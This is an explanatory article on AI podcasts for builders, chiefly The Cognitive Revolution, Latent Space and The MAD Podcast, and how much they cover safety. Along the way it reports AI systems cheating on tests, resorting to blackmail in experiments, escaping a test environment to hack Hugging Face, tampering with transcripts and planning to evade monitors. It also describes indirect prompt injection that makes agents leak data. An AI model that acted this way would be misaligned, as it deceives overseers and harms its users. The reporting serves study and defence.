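# The Cognitive Revolution and other AI podcasts for engineers and founders that also cover safety

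## What is The Cognitive Revolution, and what makes a podcast builder-facing?

The Cognitive Revolution is an interview podcast about artificial intelligence that Nathan Labenz, a technology entrepreneur, has hosted since February 2023. His guests are mostly founders, engineers and researchers, and the subjects range from new AI products to whether people will keep control of the systems they are making. On 28 November 2026, Labenz interviewed the chief technology officer of Lovable, whose product lets non-engineers build software, according to the show's listing on Pod Engine, a podcast analytics service that compiles the listing from the show's public feed. A week earlier, he had talked to two former AI advisers to President Biden about using an American lead over China to work on safety.

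Other podcasts for people who work in AI also cover some safety topics. Founders and engineers decide many details of how AI systems work and how soon they reach the public. A podcast they already listen to for product news could introduce safety research to those who would never look for a show about AI risk.

### The start of the show

Labenz started the podcast with Erik Torenberg, an investor who was building a podcast network called Turpentine. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz bought Turpentine in April 2025, as Torenberg announced in *Joining a16z*. At launch, Labenz and Torenberg promised a weekly show on which they would "interview the builders on the edge of AI". The first episode came out on 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Why AI Will Cause a Cognitive Revolution* (2023), released a week later, Torenberg spent 81 minutes asking Labenz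 what the show was for. The transcript, which is on the show's website under a different title, *The Upside and Downside Case for AI*, is the fullest account of the original plan.

Torenberg's model was Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast he admired because its hosts explained current events and why they mattered, and held debates. Labenz wanted guests who were "already living in the future", by which he meant people working with the newest tools who had an ambitious plan for one area of life. His example was the founder of Replika, a company that sells AI companions. An early page for The Cognitive Revolution includes a Business Insider passage in which the hosts contrast such guests with "people analyzing from the sidelines".

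The name reflects how large a change Labenz expected AI to bring. He considered computers, mobile phones and even electricity too small as comparisons, and preferred the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought AI would take over a growing share of mental work, as machines had earlier taken over physical work.

The Cognitive Revolution has covered the dangers of AI from the beginning. The second episode turns to them about 44 minutes in, where Labenz begins with his own introduction to the subject through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argued long before today's models existed that AI could go catastrophically wrong for humanity. Labenz had read him since about 2007 and found his arguments compelling but highly speculative. He came to think of AI much as he thought of asteroids, as a threat that seemed unlikely to end in disaster but that some people should be watching. He did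 not think he had the mathematical ability to do that work himself, so he supported those who did and continued his career as an entrepreneur.

Labenz spent most of that career at Waymark, a company he founded and ran as chief executive. Its browser tool let small businesses make their own videos. Customers told him that the tool was easy to use but that they still had no idea what to put in a video. Then OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write a usable first draft of a script. For six months Labenz stopped nearly all his other work at the company, including board meetings, to rebuild the product around AI. Routine business piled up, and he had to choose between running the company and working on the technology. He chose the technology and made the head of operations and product chief executive. He stayed at Waymark in a research and development role that became part-time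 as the models got easier to use. He also joined the group that tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, calls himself an "AI scout". In the spring 2023 episode *Scouting the AI Revolution*, he said he took the idea partly from Julia Galef's *The Scout Mindset*, a book about wanting accurate beliefs even when they are uncomfortable. He aimed to spend half his time reading papers, trying all sorts of AI products and interviewing people for the show, with the goal of having no major blind spots. About a year later he admitted that this goal was out of reach, because AI was spreading into so much of society that a scout would have to follow nearly everything. He also said that he spent little time on policy recommendations, since people were still confused about what existing systems could do.

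This helps explain the show's odd mixture of product demonstrations and papers on deceptive behaviour in models. Both are evidence for someone trying to find out what AI systems can do, so there is no particular reason to keep them on separate podcasts.

### From interviews to live mornings

Torenberg's role shrank over time. In 2024, Labenz's standard introduction still named Torenberg as co-host. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the two recorded The Cognitive Revolution's *Is AI Stalling Out?*, which first ran on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast with Torenberg as the interviewer. In it, Torenberg described their partnership as one "with you leading Cognitive Revolution". By November 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's home page listed only Labenz as host.

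On 17 December 2025, Labenz held what The Cognitive Revolution's *AI 2025 → 2026 Live Show* introduced as the podcast's first live show. It had a five-hour slot, and the guest list in AI:AM's *AI In Review* (2025) includes a member of the New York State Assembly, a Cornell researcher and the head of a benchmark for AI reasoning. A second live show followed on 11 February 2026. AI:AM's *Cognitive Revolution LIVE* (2026) lists it as three and a half hours long, with guests from Stanford University and from think tanks that work on AI policy and national security.

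These trials led to AI in the AM, or AI:AM, a live programme that Labenz and Prakash Narayanan began on 1 June 2026 and broadcast on most weekday mornings that month. Narayanan studied electrical engineering at Stanford and worked in investment banking and distressed debt before building with AI. According to the programme's website, he leans towards deployment and the economic upside, while Labenz leans towards research, safety and the risks of rapid gains in capability. The *AI:AM* feed on Apple Podcasts has ten episodes from 1 to 17 June, each lasting between two hours three minutes and two hours 48 minutes. On 10 June the guests were two founders of a new organisation for alignment theory (the study of how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend), followed by the founder of Julius, which sells AI agents for data analysis. On 16 June the guests included the host of Doom Debates,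 a podcast about AI catastrophe, and a founder who automates supply chains.

The hosts make a shorter version because few people can watch that much live television about AI. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), the first highlights edition, appeared in the main podcast feed on 6 June and ran for 82 minutes. The programme relaunched in August with four live mornings and nine guests. Torenberg had wondered aloud in February 2023 when AI would replace the two hosts and whether the audience would notice. In the highlights from the relaunch week, a synthetic copy of Labenz's voice reads the links between the clips.

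By 1 December 2026 Pod Engine had counted 405 episodes of The Cognitive Revolution, the latest from 28 November. That is about two a week since the launch. The feed description still includes the word "biweekly", which is correct if it means twice a week, but the description also still lists Torenberg as an interviewer and Turpentine as the network. MyPodcastData's *The Cognitive Revolution* listed 352 episodes in June 2026, so Labenz added 53 in roughly half a year, some of them highlights from the morning programme.

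Most episodes are long. The second episode runs 81 minutes, MyPodcastData lists a May 2024 emergency episode on a California bill to regulate AI at a few seconds under two hours, and the highlights for late June 2026 run about an hour and 55 minutes. Keeping up with the main feed alone would take about three or four hours a week.

### Builder-facing and safety-branded podcasts

A builder is someone who makes AI products or systems for a living, such as an engineer, a founder or a product lead. Lovable's chief technology officer is one. A builder-facing podcast is made mainly for these people and usually covers models, tools, companies and technique. One example is Chain of Thought, which its host, Conor Bronsdon, makes "for engineers, founders, and operators shipping AI". Another is Latent Space, whose website has the motto "The AI Engineer publication".

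Much of these shows' content is capability news, or reports of what new AI models and products can do. For instance, Labenz pointed out in his 2025 conversation with Torenberg that the first public version of GPT-4 could take in only about fifteen pages of text at a time, while the 2025 models with the largest capacity could reason over dozens of research papers at once.

Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended, understanding them, and measuring and limiting their dangers. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, gave an example on the morning programme in August 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) reports him saying that the UK AI Security Institute had found 19 incidents of AI agents doing something unsanctioned across 122 test runs, though only one was egregious. He added that some of the tasks may have been impossible, and that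 agents cheat more when honest approaches fail.

A safety-branded podcast presents itself as being about AI safety or AI risk. One example is Consistently Candid, hosted by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse. Labenz appeared on it around mid-2024, then republished the conversation on his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, as *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*. Podcasters call an episode that another podcast republishes to its own subscribers a cross-post.

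Labenz's introduction to that cross-post is the best evidence that the two kinds of show differ in more than their labels. He told his listeners that The Cognitive Revolution approaches AI from the perspective of engineers, researchers and enthusiasts. He tends to assume they are already sold on the benefits, so he feels compelled to remind them how much nobody knows. Hastings-Woodhouse's listeners were already quite worried, so he spent the second half of that conversation on why he doesn't think catastrophe is close to inevitable. His opinions presumably hadn't changed between recordings, but he chose what to stress based on what he thought each audience already believed. People who heard only one of the two podcasts would come away with rather different ideas of how worried he is, depending on which one they heard.

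The distinction between the two kinds of podcast therefore depends on the intended audience and the usual subject, which sometimes suggest different classifications. The AI Daily Brief, a news programme by Nathaniel Whittemore, falls between the categories. Its description on Podfriend begins with new creative tools and ends with "alignment and x-risk" (existential risk), and Podfriend recommends it to builders, executives, investors and curious listeners. AI in the AM also falls between the categories because its hosts intend it for people who fund and govern AI as well as those who build it.

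The Cognitive Revolution is builder-facing in its intended audience, but its subject matter is much harder to classify. In November 2026 its home page listed interviews on understanding a model's internal workings, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and American strategy for superintelligence, alongside highlights that included computer memory and the trade in AI chips. The intended audience is not quite fixed either. Labenz's official biography on the show's website describes him as helping "business, policy, and academic leaders" keep up with AI, a different group from the engineers and enthusiasts of 2024. Such descriptions are also partly marketing, so they are better evidence of whom a host hopes to reach than of who listens.

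Labenz has tried to use the show to bring builders towards safety. The notes to his December 2025 live show, as they appear on Moon.fm's *The Cognitive Revolution*, open with an announcement "for AI builders" about a fellowship at MATS, a programme that trains people for research on AI alignment and governance. The notice makes sense if the audience includes engineers and founders who would never subscribe to Consistently Candid. It may, but the listeners who stay for the safety episodes may also be people who already follow the subject elsewhere, in which case the show adds little to what safety-branded podcasts already do.

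A second doubt concerns the hosts' commercial interests. Podcasts of this kind get part of their income from advertisements that the host reads aloud during the episode. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026) opens with one for Mercury, a financial technology company, in which Labenz mentions that he has given Mercury payment cards to his own AI agents and adds, "I am genuinely impressed". The episode's other sponsor was Claude, the AI model that Anthropic sells, and one of the guests discussed Anthropic's research on what makes its models more or less likely to resort to blackmail. Labenz also founded an AI company, and Torenberg invests in start-ups. We therefore need evidence on whether this format reaches people whom safety-branded shows do not, and whether the hosts' other interests alter what they say to those people.

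## How does The Cognitive Revolution combine product news with safety?

Some of the show's safety material takes up only a few minutes of an interview about something else. On 22 February 2026, the podcast released an episode with Olive Song of MiniMax, a Chinese company whose M2 model anyone can download and run. Most of the episode is about training models and building coding agents. In the feed's chapter list, five and a half of the 55 minutes are listed under "Alignment, safety and feedback" (Torenberg and Labenz, 2026). Labenz does not seem to have asked the questions in that chapter himself. He combined a conference talk with an interview from another podcast, Inference, and the safety chapter comes after the talk.

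Labenz's own product interviews have similar passages. Three days later he published a conversation with Karan Singhal, who runs health AI at OpenAI. A chapter of nearly 13 minutes, "Scalable oversight and alignment", covers how people can supervise AI systems that do a job better than they can. This is a practical problem for OpenAI's health models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity?*, a cross-post from April 2026, Labenz explains that OpenAI worked with more than 250 doctors to train and grade the models, and that the newest ones now beat those doctors at judging AI answers. But the chapter starts an hour and 38 minutes into the Singhal episode, so only quite committed listeners would have heard it.

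Other episodes are entirely about safety. On 24 May 2026, the guest was Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies whether AI models resist being turned off and whether they can copy themselves to other computers. According to The Cognitive Revolution's description, he argued that only an international agreement to pause recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) can prevent people from losing control. He also gave security advice for people who use AI agents, which builders could apply right away. In early November, Labenz interviewed Curt Tigges of Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model). The episode's title on the show's home page includes the words "Agentic Interp, Monosemanticity & Reverse Engineering", so it was probably not meant for beginners.

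Labenz also borrows from safety-branded podcasts. In late 2024, he republished an interview with an OpenAI employee by Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates. In spring 2025, the two recorded a joint episode about the news, and each published it. He also cross-posts product and science material, such as a Latent Space interview, posted on 1 February 2026, in which Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan discuss AI for biology.

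Finally, the show carries notices asking listeners to consider safety work. The notes for the December 2025 live show include a MATS announcement inviting builders to leave their names through a link that ends with the podcast's initials, which would let MATS count how many people came from the show. In February 2026, three episodes carried a recruitment notice from GovAI, a research organisation that advises governments and companies on advanced AI. GovAI was offering one-year posts for people moving into AI policy and longer ones for experienced researchers. Torenberg and Labenz list GovAI among the sponsors, alongside companies that sell coding and office software.

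### One week in June 2026

The highlights from the morning programme cover all of these subjects in one recording. The edition for the week of 22 June 2026 is worth following from start to finish because The Cognitive Revolution published a full transcript, including the remarks Labenz reads between clips. He opens by asking how well anyone understands what is inside AI systems and where they are taking us. He then starts with how models work internally and moves on to broader topics.

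The opening guest is Cameron Berg, who runs a small laboratory, Reciprocal Research, that looks for evidence of consciousness in AI. Berg wants people to argue about numbers because he thinks thousands of years of arguing about philosophy have got them nowhere. He breaks each of the main scientific theories of consciousness into specific features that a conscious system should have. He then gives three leading AI models a technical description of a system, such as a bee's nervous system or a chatbot, and has them score it from one to ten on each feature. The three models ranked the systems in the same order. A leading language model scored about 30% and a bee 46 or 47%. The same language model scored 40 to 45% when working as an agent that could make lasting changes to a project.

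Berg explains that these percentages measure how far a system has the features that are important according to the theories, so they mean nothing to someone who rejects the theories. He also admits that using AI models to judge AI models is somewhat circular. The judges gave higher scores when he told them that they were identical to the system described, and he trusts the lower scores more.

Labenz then asks what any of this has to do with safety. Berg answers that some internal states affect behaviour whether or not the model feels anything. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to find treasure and avoid potholes in a maze, using emojis with no obvious meaning. The training drew on a scale already present inside the model, which ran from things going well to things going badly. When the researchers pushed the model towards the bad end, it began doubting its answers to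 maths problems. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests, its model resorted to blackmail much less when researchers turned up a representation of calmness and much more when they turned up desperation. This gives engineers a possible explanation for erratic behaviour as well as a moral question.

After 23 minutes, Labenz says "we widen the lens to the whole civilization" and introduces David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto who has also worked at Anthropic. Duvenaud co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about how people could lose control of their future through many small, sensible decisions to hand work over to AI. He asks listeners to imagine monkeys who trade bananas and watch humans build a city. The monkeys assume that they will always be in charge because the humans will always need bananas.

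The argument depends on whether people remain useful as workers. Duvenaud points out that states have mostly had to keep their citizens alive and reasonably healthy because they needed farmers and soldiers. He thinks a North Korean farmer should fear robot farmers more than a robot dictator. Economists usually reply with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can be paid to do what they are least bad at. Duvenaud accepts that losing 99% of jobs again might be fine, as it was when most people left farming. But he expects AI to take practically all of them, and says that in many cases employing an unreliable person already costs more than it is worth. He worries that people will starve, and puts the chance of doom at about 80%, depending on how it is defined.

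Narayanan, the co-host, asks whether it matters who is in control if people still flourish. Duvenaud replies that this would be fine if they did, but he doesn't expect them to. He suggests restricting the manufacture of advanced chips, an idea he credits to David Krueger, and thinking much harder about which futures one would accept. He also says that preserving Earth as a slow zone for humans might require banning a long list of things from the first day, including AI research and start-ups. This is startling to hear on a podcast for founders, even though he presents the bans as a terrible sacrifice.

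Labenz then turns from the long run to a nearer problem. Michiel Bakker, who teaches at MIT and has worked at Google DeepMind, spends about seven minutes on Europe. He cares about AI safety but thinks Europe cannot regulate companies that don't need the European market. Computing power is scarce, and he repeats a rough estimate that AI companies use only about a third of theirs to serve customers. A company rushing to build its next model might therefore give up its European sales if the rules became too troublesome. Bakker seems to support stricter rules in America and faster development in Europe, and he asks listeners to see why the two positions are consistent.

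The next guest, Shawn Wang, who is known as swyx and co-hosts Latent Space, discusses a test he helped build for AI coding agents. He cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that about half of the code that passes a popular test is too poor for a human to accept into a project. Models change files they should have left alone, or cheat on the test. His team keeps a list of about 20 ways they do this. Safety researchers study the same behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Wang wants listeners to use better tests and to demand code that other people or agents can maintain.

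Several of the later guests also describe misbehaving models as a business problem. Bing Xu runs thousands of agents that rewrite the software controlling AI chips, and he finds that the group makes no progress if the agents keep agreeing with each other. Robbie Goldfarb's company, Forum AI, asked experts about AI systems that grade other AI systems. The experts generally approved of the graders' instructions but disagreed with more than half of the grades. His team also checked about 2,500 answers about the news from each of several chatbots and found factual errors in about a third of them. Other clips are purely commercial, such as Eric Olson on using tiny models for simple tasks and Tricia Martinez on financing data centres.

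Product news and safety come closest to meeting in the last interview. Eric Vaughan, who runs the software company IgniteTech, replaced about 80% of his staff after most of them resisted his plans for AI. Labenz says he worries about the other 80% in the wider economy and asks Vaughan about them. Vaughan says he worries too. He would teach people skills and enthusiasm, and he thinks those who refuse should be left to their own devices. His answer is reasonable about retraining, but Duvenaud had argued that AI could make even willing and skilled people uncompetitive. In the highlights, nobody raises this argument with Vaughan or any of the other founders.

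Labenz ends by claiming that the common thread was how much of this is under our control and for how long. That fits models that cheat and mass replacement of staff, but it is a stretch for data centre finance. His links move smoothly between subjects, but the guests rarely answer one another, partly because the clips come from separate conversations. A founder could find Duvenaud persuasive and still get no help in deciding whether his argument should affect how they think about coding tests. The time is still divided fairly evenly, with about 53 minutes for Berg, Duvenaud and Bakker, including an advertisement, and a little under an hour for the engineers and executives.

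### A count of 22 episodes

One edition of the highlights may not be typical of the feed, so the count below covers 22 episodes from 2026, in three runs of consecutive episodes. It is based on titles and written descriptions, not chapter lists, links or advertisements. A topic counts if it appears in the title, has a guest of its own or fills at least one sentence of the description. Product topics include what AI can do and how people build, sell and use it. Safety topics include safety research and policies to limit the dangers of AI. An episode with a topic of each kind goes under "both".

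| Episodes in 2026 | Mainly product | Both | Mainly safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January to 25 February | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 May to 13 June | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 21 to 28 November | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 3 |

The three safety episodes are interviews with Ladish, with Ben Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about how to help AI go well, and with two former Biden advisers in November. Five of the seven episodes in the middle column come from live shows with several guests. So the mix of product news and safety that Labenz is known for comes mostly from having different episodes on each, and from the live shows. An ordinary interview with one company is usually about that company.

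The rule makes a large difference to the totals because six of the 12 product episodes mention a safety topic in part of a sentence. If a passing mention were enough, there would be six product episodes, 13 that combine product and safety, and three on safety. For example, The Cognitive Revolution's description of a June interview about AI systems that keep learning ends with their implications for "privacy, alignment, and the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). One of the six episodes that would change category is an interview with the founder of a company that uses AI against hackers, which some people would call safety work anyway.

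Episode descriptions can also misrepresent the recordings. The MiniMax and OpenAI episodes count as mainly about products, although both have chapters on alignment. The description of an interview with the founders of Blitzy, which sells an AI coding system, mentions no safety topic, but the episode has a chapter on "strange behaviors". Descriptions could also overstate safety coverage, since a line about safety might refer to a single question. For the November stretch, the only text available was Pod Engine's one-sentence summaries, which leave little room for a secondary topic.

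### What Labenz hopes for and fears

Labenz doesn't see product news and safety as opposing sides of an argument. He explained why in early 2024 in *Nathan Labenz on recent AI breakthroughs*, an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, using self-driving cars as his example. Driving already kills many people, the leading companies' figures suggested that their cars were safer than human drivers, and a car "can only do one thing," so it won't unexpectedly start doing science. He wanted one himself and thought it would protect the less competent drivers in his family. He saw a system that can do science and pursue any long-range goal someone gives it as a different kind of technology.

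He hoped that holding both opinions in public would make it harder for people to split into camps. He told Wiblin that he agreed with 80 or even 90% of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Marc Andreessen, whose firm later bought the network that carries the show. But he objected to Andreessen's list of enemies. He said it was as though aliens had arrived and people had started choosing sides before finding out what the aliens wanted.

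He also doesn't assume that a product with a single purpose is harmless. Early on, he cited the founder of Replika as an example of an ideal guest, but interviewing her left him with very mixed feelings about AI companions. He thought they might comfort lonely people, but he advised parents to keep children away from them because a company under pressure to grow would try to hold a child's attention.

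The distinction between narrow and general systems is clear enough for cars but less helpful for most of what the podcast covers, because chatbots and coding agents are already general systems. Labenz made another argument for these on Consistently Candid in mid-2024. He believed that GPT-4 was powerful enough to be very useful but too weak to get out of control. He wanted people to adopt existing models faster while companies paused before making much larger ones, and guessed that there was room for about one more big increase in scale. On this view, product news could help the case for caution, since people who knew what current models could do might be happier to wait for the next. But the companies did not pause, and by June 2026 his guests were discussing GPT-5.5.

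The sweet spot was one of eight reasons Labenz gave that podcast's already worried audience for not being a "hardcore doomer", according to The Cognitive Revolution's transcript. He also said that models understood human values better than early writers on AI risk had led him to expect, that interpretability research was going well, and that the heads of the leading AI companies had at least engaged seriously with the arguments about danger. He thought his hopes about China were the most likely of the eight to fail. Hastings-Woodhouse reasonably objected that a system might understand human values without caring about them. Labenz agreed that nobody knew what the models cared about.

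By April 2026, Labenz had become slightly more hopeful. He gave three reasons in his introduction when The Cognitive Revolution republished his February appearance on The Intelligence Horizon, a podcast by two Yale students. Powerful AI seemed to require enormous resources, so someone was unlikely to build it unnoticed. The three leading companies were at least reasonably responsible, and alignment methods were working better than he had expected. He said he would sooner trust Claude with his email than a human assistant he had interviewed a couple of times. He also had a personal reason to value these products, because during his son's cancer treatment over the previous months he had found the newest models as good as the hospital's senior doctors.

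He places his hope in several imperfect protections working together. Developers would make models less likely to misbehave, other systems would watch for any remaining misbehavior, and mathematical proofs would help remove some weaknesses from software. Governments would also prepare for pandemics in case someone used AI to make a pathogen. He would like something better and regularly asks researchers whether anyone has a method that could really work, but he says that basically nobody does.

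One of the students, Will Sanok Dufallo, pressed him on this, saying that early warnings about AI concerned systems that pursue goals, and that companies were now training models to do that without knowing how to specify a goal that would be safe to pursue to the limit. Labenz called this a pretty good argument but replied that many AI systems of similar strength would keep each other in check, so a single faulty one would probably not take over the world. He conceded that they might settle into a balance that had no place for humans, which is close to what Duvenaud fears.

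He makes the same distinction in policy as he does when talking about cars. He opposes politicians forbidding chatbots from giving medical advice, and told the students, "I want my self-driving cars." But he wants the government to restrain the race between companies trying to automate AI research, especially because their leaders have said for years that it could end very badly.

### Whether the warnings get lost

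Shapira thinks most of Labenz's worry about AI never reaches the audience. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI News Crossover*, he asked Labenz for his p(doom), his estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. Labenz answered 10 to 90%, with more weight on the lower end. Shapira, whose own estimate is 50%, considered this perfectly sensible and ranked Labenz among the most reasonable podcast hosts on the subject. But he doubted that a technical person who found the show and listened to ten episodes would realise how much danger the host thought they were in.

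Labenz took the criticism seriously. He said he tries to be sincere about both his enthusiasm and his fear, and that he mentions how uncertain the future is in almost every episode. He said he is restrained partly because he is not very emotional and is a little afraid of being wrong. He also wondered whether he had become the "boiled frog", so used to a 10 or 20% chance of disaster that he no longer sounded alarmed.

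His main defence was that he distinguished between dangers he considers possible in theory and those he has enough evidence to warn people about credibly now, and he had made many episodes about the second kind. He gave the example of Sakana, a company that announced an AI system for writing faster chip software and then had to apologise because the system had found a way to cheat on the measurements. Decision-makers could hardly dismiss that as staged by researchers. He expected to sound more alarmed as such cases accumulated.

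By the time he published the conversation, he had also begun mentioning the "incredibly high stakes" of advanced AI in every episode, usually in his introduction. This is an easy and sensible remedy, though a sentence before a two-hour interview about software may not leave much of an impression. The strength of these mentions varies. In his introduction to the April 2026 cross-post, he gives the 10 to 90% estimate and calls the risks very real, while in the one for the June highlights he raises only the question of where AI is taking us.

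The episode count allows a rough test of Shapira's example. Someone who subscribed on 29 January 2026 and listened to the next nine episodes would have heard none devoted to safety. The clearest warning came on 14 February, when Jeremie Harris discussed people's lack of control over superhuman AI on a live show that also covered cancer treatment. Within about two weeks, someone who started on 9 May would have heard Ladish call for an international pause, and two days later they would have heard Todd discuss loss of control. Shapira's example therefore holds for some runs of ten episodes but not others, even after Labenz changed his introductions.

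## How do other podcasts for AI practitioners treat safety?

Shapira worried that someone could hear ten episodes of The Cognitive Revolution and miss the danger. That is unlikely with Last Week in AI, a news podcast by Andrey Kurenkov and Jeremie Harris, because most weeks they sort the news under fixed headings that include "Policy & Safety" as well as "Tools & Apps" and "Projects & Open Source". The show's description doesn't name an audience, but many of the stories are about model architectures and training methods, so listeners need some technical background. Harris was a guest on Labenz's live show in February 2026.

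Last Week in AI has run the segment since at least mid-2024, when one episode's chapter list gave it about 23 minutes. The stories included a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of artificial general intelligence by 2027 and a warning from OpenAI insiders about a reckless race. In the five episodes from 15 July to 8 September 2026, the segment took up about three hours and ten minutes out of eight, according to the show's published timestamps. Its length ranged from about 16 to 74 minutes.

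The longest came on 11 August, when Kurenkov and Harris moved it to the front of the programme. News had broken in July that an OpenAI model had escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing it and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to its test. The hosts spent about 29 minutes on later reports about the incident, including one that OpenAI's agents had planned their hacking on a message board without the company noticing. They then discussed similar cases at Anthropic, Meta, the Chinese company Moonshot and the UK AI Security Institute. Altogether, they talked for 48 minutes about AI systems doing things nobody had authorised.

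A programme like this has no guest to press, so the hosts contribute mainly by choosing what to explain and what to revisit. On 8 September they spent almost 14 more minutes on the Hugging Face story because new details had come out. Thousands of agents had taken part, and some had tampered with the transcripts of their actions.

The heading is broad, however. In the same episode, it also covered a court ruling about the Trump administration's blacklisting of Anthropic and an argument over training models on copyrighted material, which together took about ten minutes. Some safety news was under "Tools & Apps", where the hosts spent nearly nine minutes on Astra, a model OpenAI was about to release, including its hacking ability and a design that makes its reasoning harder to monitor. So listeners who used the timestamps to skip the safety segment would still have heard some safety news.

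### Security, reliability and misaligned AI

Latent Space calls itself "The podcast by and for AI Engineers!" It consists mostly of interviews, which run from about 20 minutes to two hours. In spring 2026, its subjects included software that saves doctors paperwork, a prompt popular with senior engineers, and how Shopify uses AI. When safety comes up, it is often as something engineers have to build into a product.

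The best example is Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* (2026), a 66-minute interview from 22 June with Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson. Both are professors at Carnegie Mellon University and founders of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses and sells protection against them. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter leads the company's four-person safety panel, which can stop the release of a model.

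Shawn Wang, the host, began by checking that the two founders treat AI models as untrusted, and Kolter confirmed that they do. Their main concern is indirect prompt injection. A coding agent has to read web pages and files that its owner doesn't control, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. If the agent follows those instructions, it may leak private data or passwords. Kolter thinks this is especially serious because so many companies use the same few models that one successful trick could work on all of them.

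Much of the conversation is about how Gray Swan looks for such tricks. It offers prizes to red teams, people who try to find harmful or unintended behaviour in a model, and about 15,000 people have joined its online community. It also trains models to do the same work. According to the Latent Space transcript, the company's automated system had recently found more weaknesses than human testers in the same time, though Fredrikson wouldn't call it superhuman yet. Ordinary leading models are bad at this job because their safety training makes them refuse. The guests also said models have not become safer just by getting bigger, so developers have to train them specifically for safety.

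In one of the company's competitions, attackers could try to deceive either a person or an AI agent doing the same tasks in a web browser. The people ranked fourth at resisting deception. This comparison helps builders decide whether to give a job to an agent, since the alternative is usually an employee who can also be deceived.

Wang knows the field well and mostly asks for explanations. He was most pessimistic about interpretability, saying that it was growing so much more slowly than AI capabilities that "we're hopelessly behind". Kolter, who called the subject a tangent, agreed that interpretability was far behind, but he had become more optimistic because coding agents could run many of the experiments that researchers used to do by hand.

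Latent Space introduced Kolter as an OpenAI board member, but none of the 17 chapters is about his work on the company's safety panel. Labenz did ask a former OpenAI director about her time there, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, whose full title includes "OpenAI Reflections". Toner had already left the board, so she was presumably freer to talk. Still, Latent Space had a rare chance to ask the person who can halt OpenAI's releases how he would decide whether to do so, and the chapter list suggests that it used the interview to discuss his start-up.

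In an interview with Carnegie Mellon University, Kolter separated immediate security threats, such as prompt injection, from AI's effects on society, catastrophic misuse by malicious people, and longer-term scenarios. Prompt injection is a security problem because an attacker turns a working system against its owner. Reliability problems are ordinary mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong file because it misinterpreted a request. A misaligned model may interpret the request correctly and have no attacker steering it, yet still pursue something its makers and users don't want.

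Some precautions help with all of these risks. An agent that can't transfer money can't lose it through confusion, send it to a thief or take it for its own purposes. But learning to filter hidden instructions out of web pages doesn't tell an engineer whether the model will cheat when there is no sign of monitoring. A capable enough model may also get around the restrictions, as OpenAI's did when it attacked Hugging Face.

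Builder-facing shows often use the word "safety" for problems engineers can already address. On 31 October 2026, Latent Space published a 26-minute interview with Aman Singh, who leads AI engineering at Arca, a wealth management company. Arca's agents analyse a client's affairs and suggest what to do, but a human adviser makes the trades. "All of our safety restrictions are fully deterministic," Singh said, meaning that ordinary code, not the model, enforces them. The company also checks for prompt injection. This is sensible engineering, and it would also restrain a misaligned agent if the code had no loopholes. But Singh's stated concern is risk to clients, and the published account doesn't cover whether a model might try to get past the limits.

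The MAD Podcast had a similar conversation on 8 October with Andy Pavlo, a database researcher. It includes just under a minute on why AI agents keep deleting companies' databases, then about two and a half minutes on guardrails. Pavlo recommends trusting an agent as much as you would a junior developer. That is decent advice about mistakes, but it doesn't address the risk that an agent is secretly working towards a different goal, which is unlikely with a junior developer.

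### When safety depends on the guest

The week before its Pavlo episode, *The MAD Podcast* covered misalignment at length. The host, Matt Turck, is an investor, and FirstMark describes the show as conversations with leaders in machine learning, AI and data. Turck aims for a wider audience than engineers. One set of show notes calls the podcast "AI for the 99%" and says listeners don't need a PhD. Most episodes are weekly interviews of an hour or a little more.

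On 1 October 2026, Turck interviewed Eric Ho for 70 minutes. Ho is the chief executive of Goodfire, the interpretability company whose researcher Labenz interviewed a month later. Ho discussed a paper on cheating, or reward hacking, by AI agents, which he compared to amoral students with a mostly absent teacher. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for a good result, so a model that finds a shortcut gets the same reward as one that does the work.

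Goodfire found that leading open-source models cheated on agent tasks up to 96% of the time. Developers often try to catch cheating by having another system read the model's written reasoning, but a model can cheat without writing anything suspicious. So Goodfire trained probes, small programs that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. The probes found a clear signal of cheating and caught some cases that monitors of the written reasoning had missed. The episode also covers a model that planned how to evade its monitor.

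On *The MAD Podcast*, Turck's chapters on "Should AI slow down?" and "Is this an alignment crisis?" last about two minutes each. He asked what engineers could do about the problem tomorrow, and whether Goodfire needs access to the most advanced models, a fair challenge to findings about open-source ones. He raised the uncomfortable questions, but two minutes isn't long to discuss whether an industry should slow down. Nearly the whole conversation was about misaligned behaviour and how to understand or detect it, apart from a few minutes on Goodfire's business and its medical research.

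This was partly because of the guest. Three weeks earlier, Turck had talked for 74 minutes with Richard Socher, whose company, Recursive, is trying to make AI that improves itself, the kind of work that Ladish wants an international agreement to pause. The interview's chapter titles cover drug discovery, robotic laboratories and what Recursive will build first, but none mentions safety or control. The closest is a five-minute chapter on whether some societies will reject AI. Of the five MAD episodes from 10 September to 15 October, only Ho's was mainly about safety.

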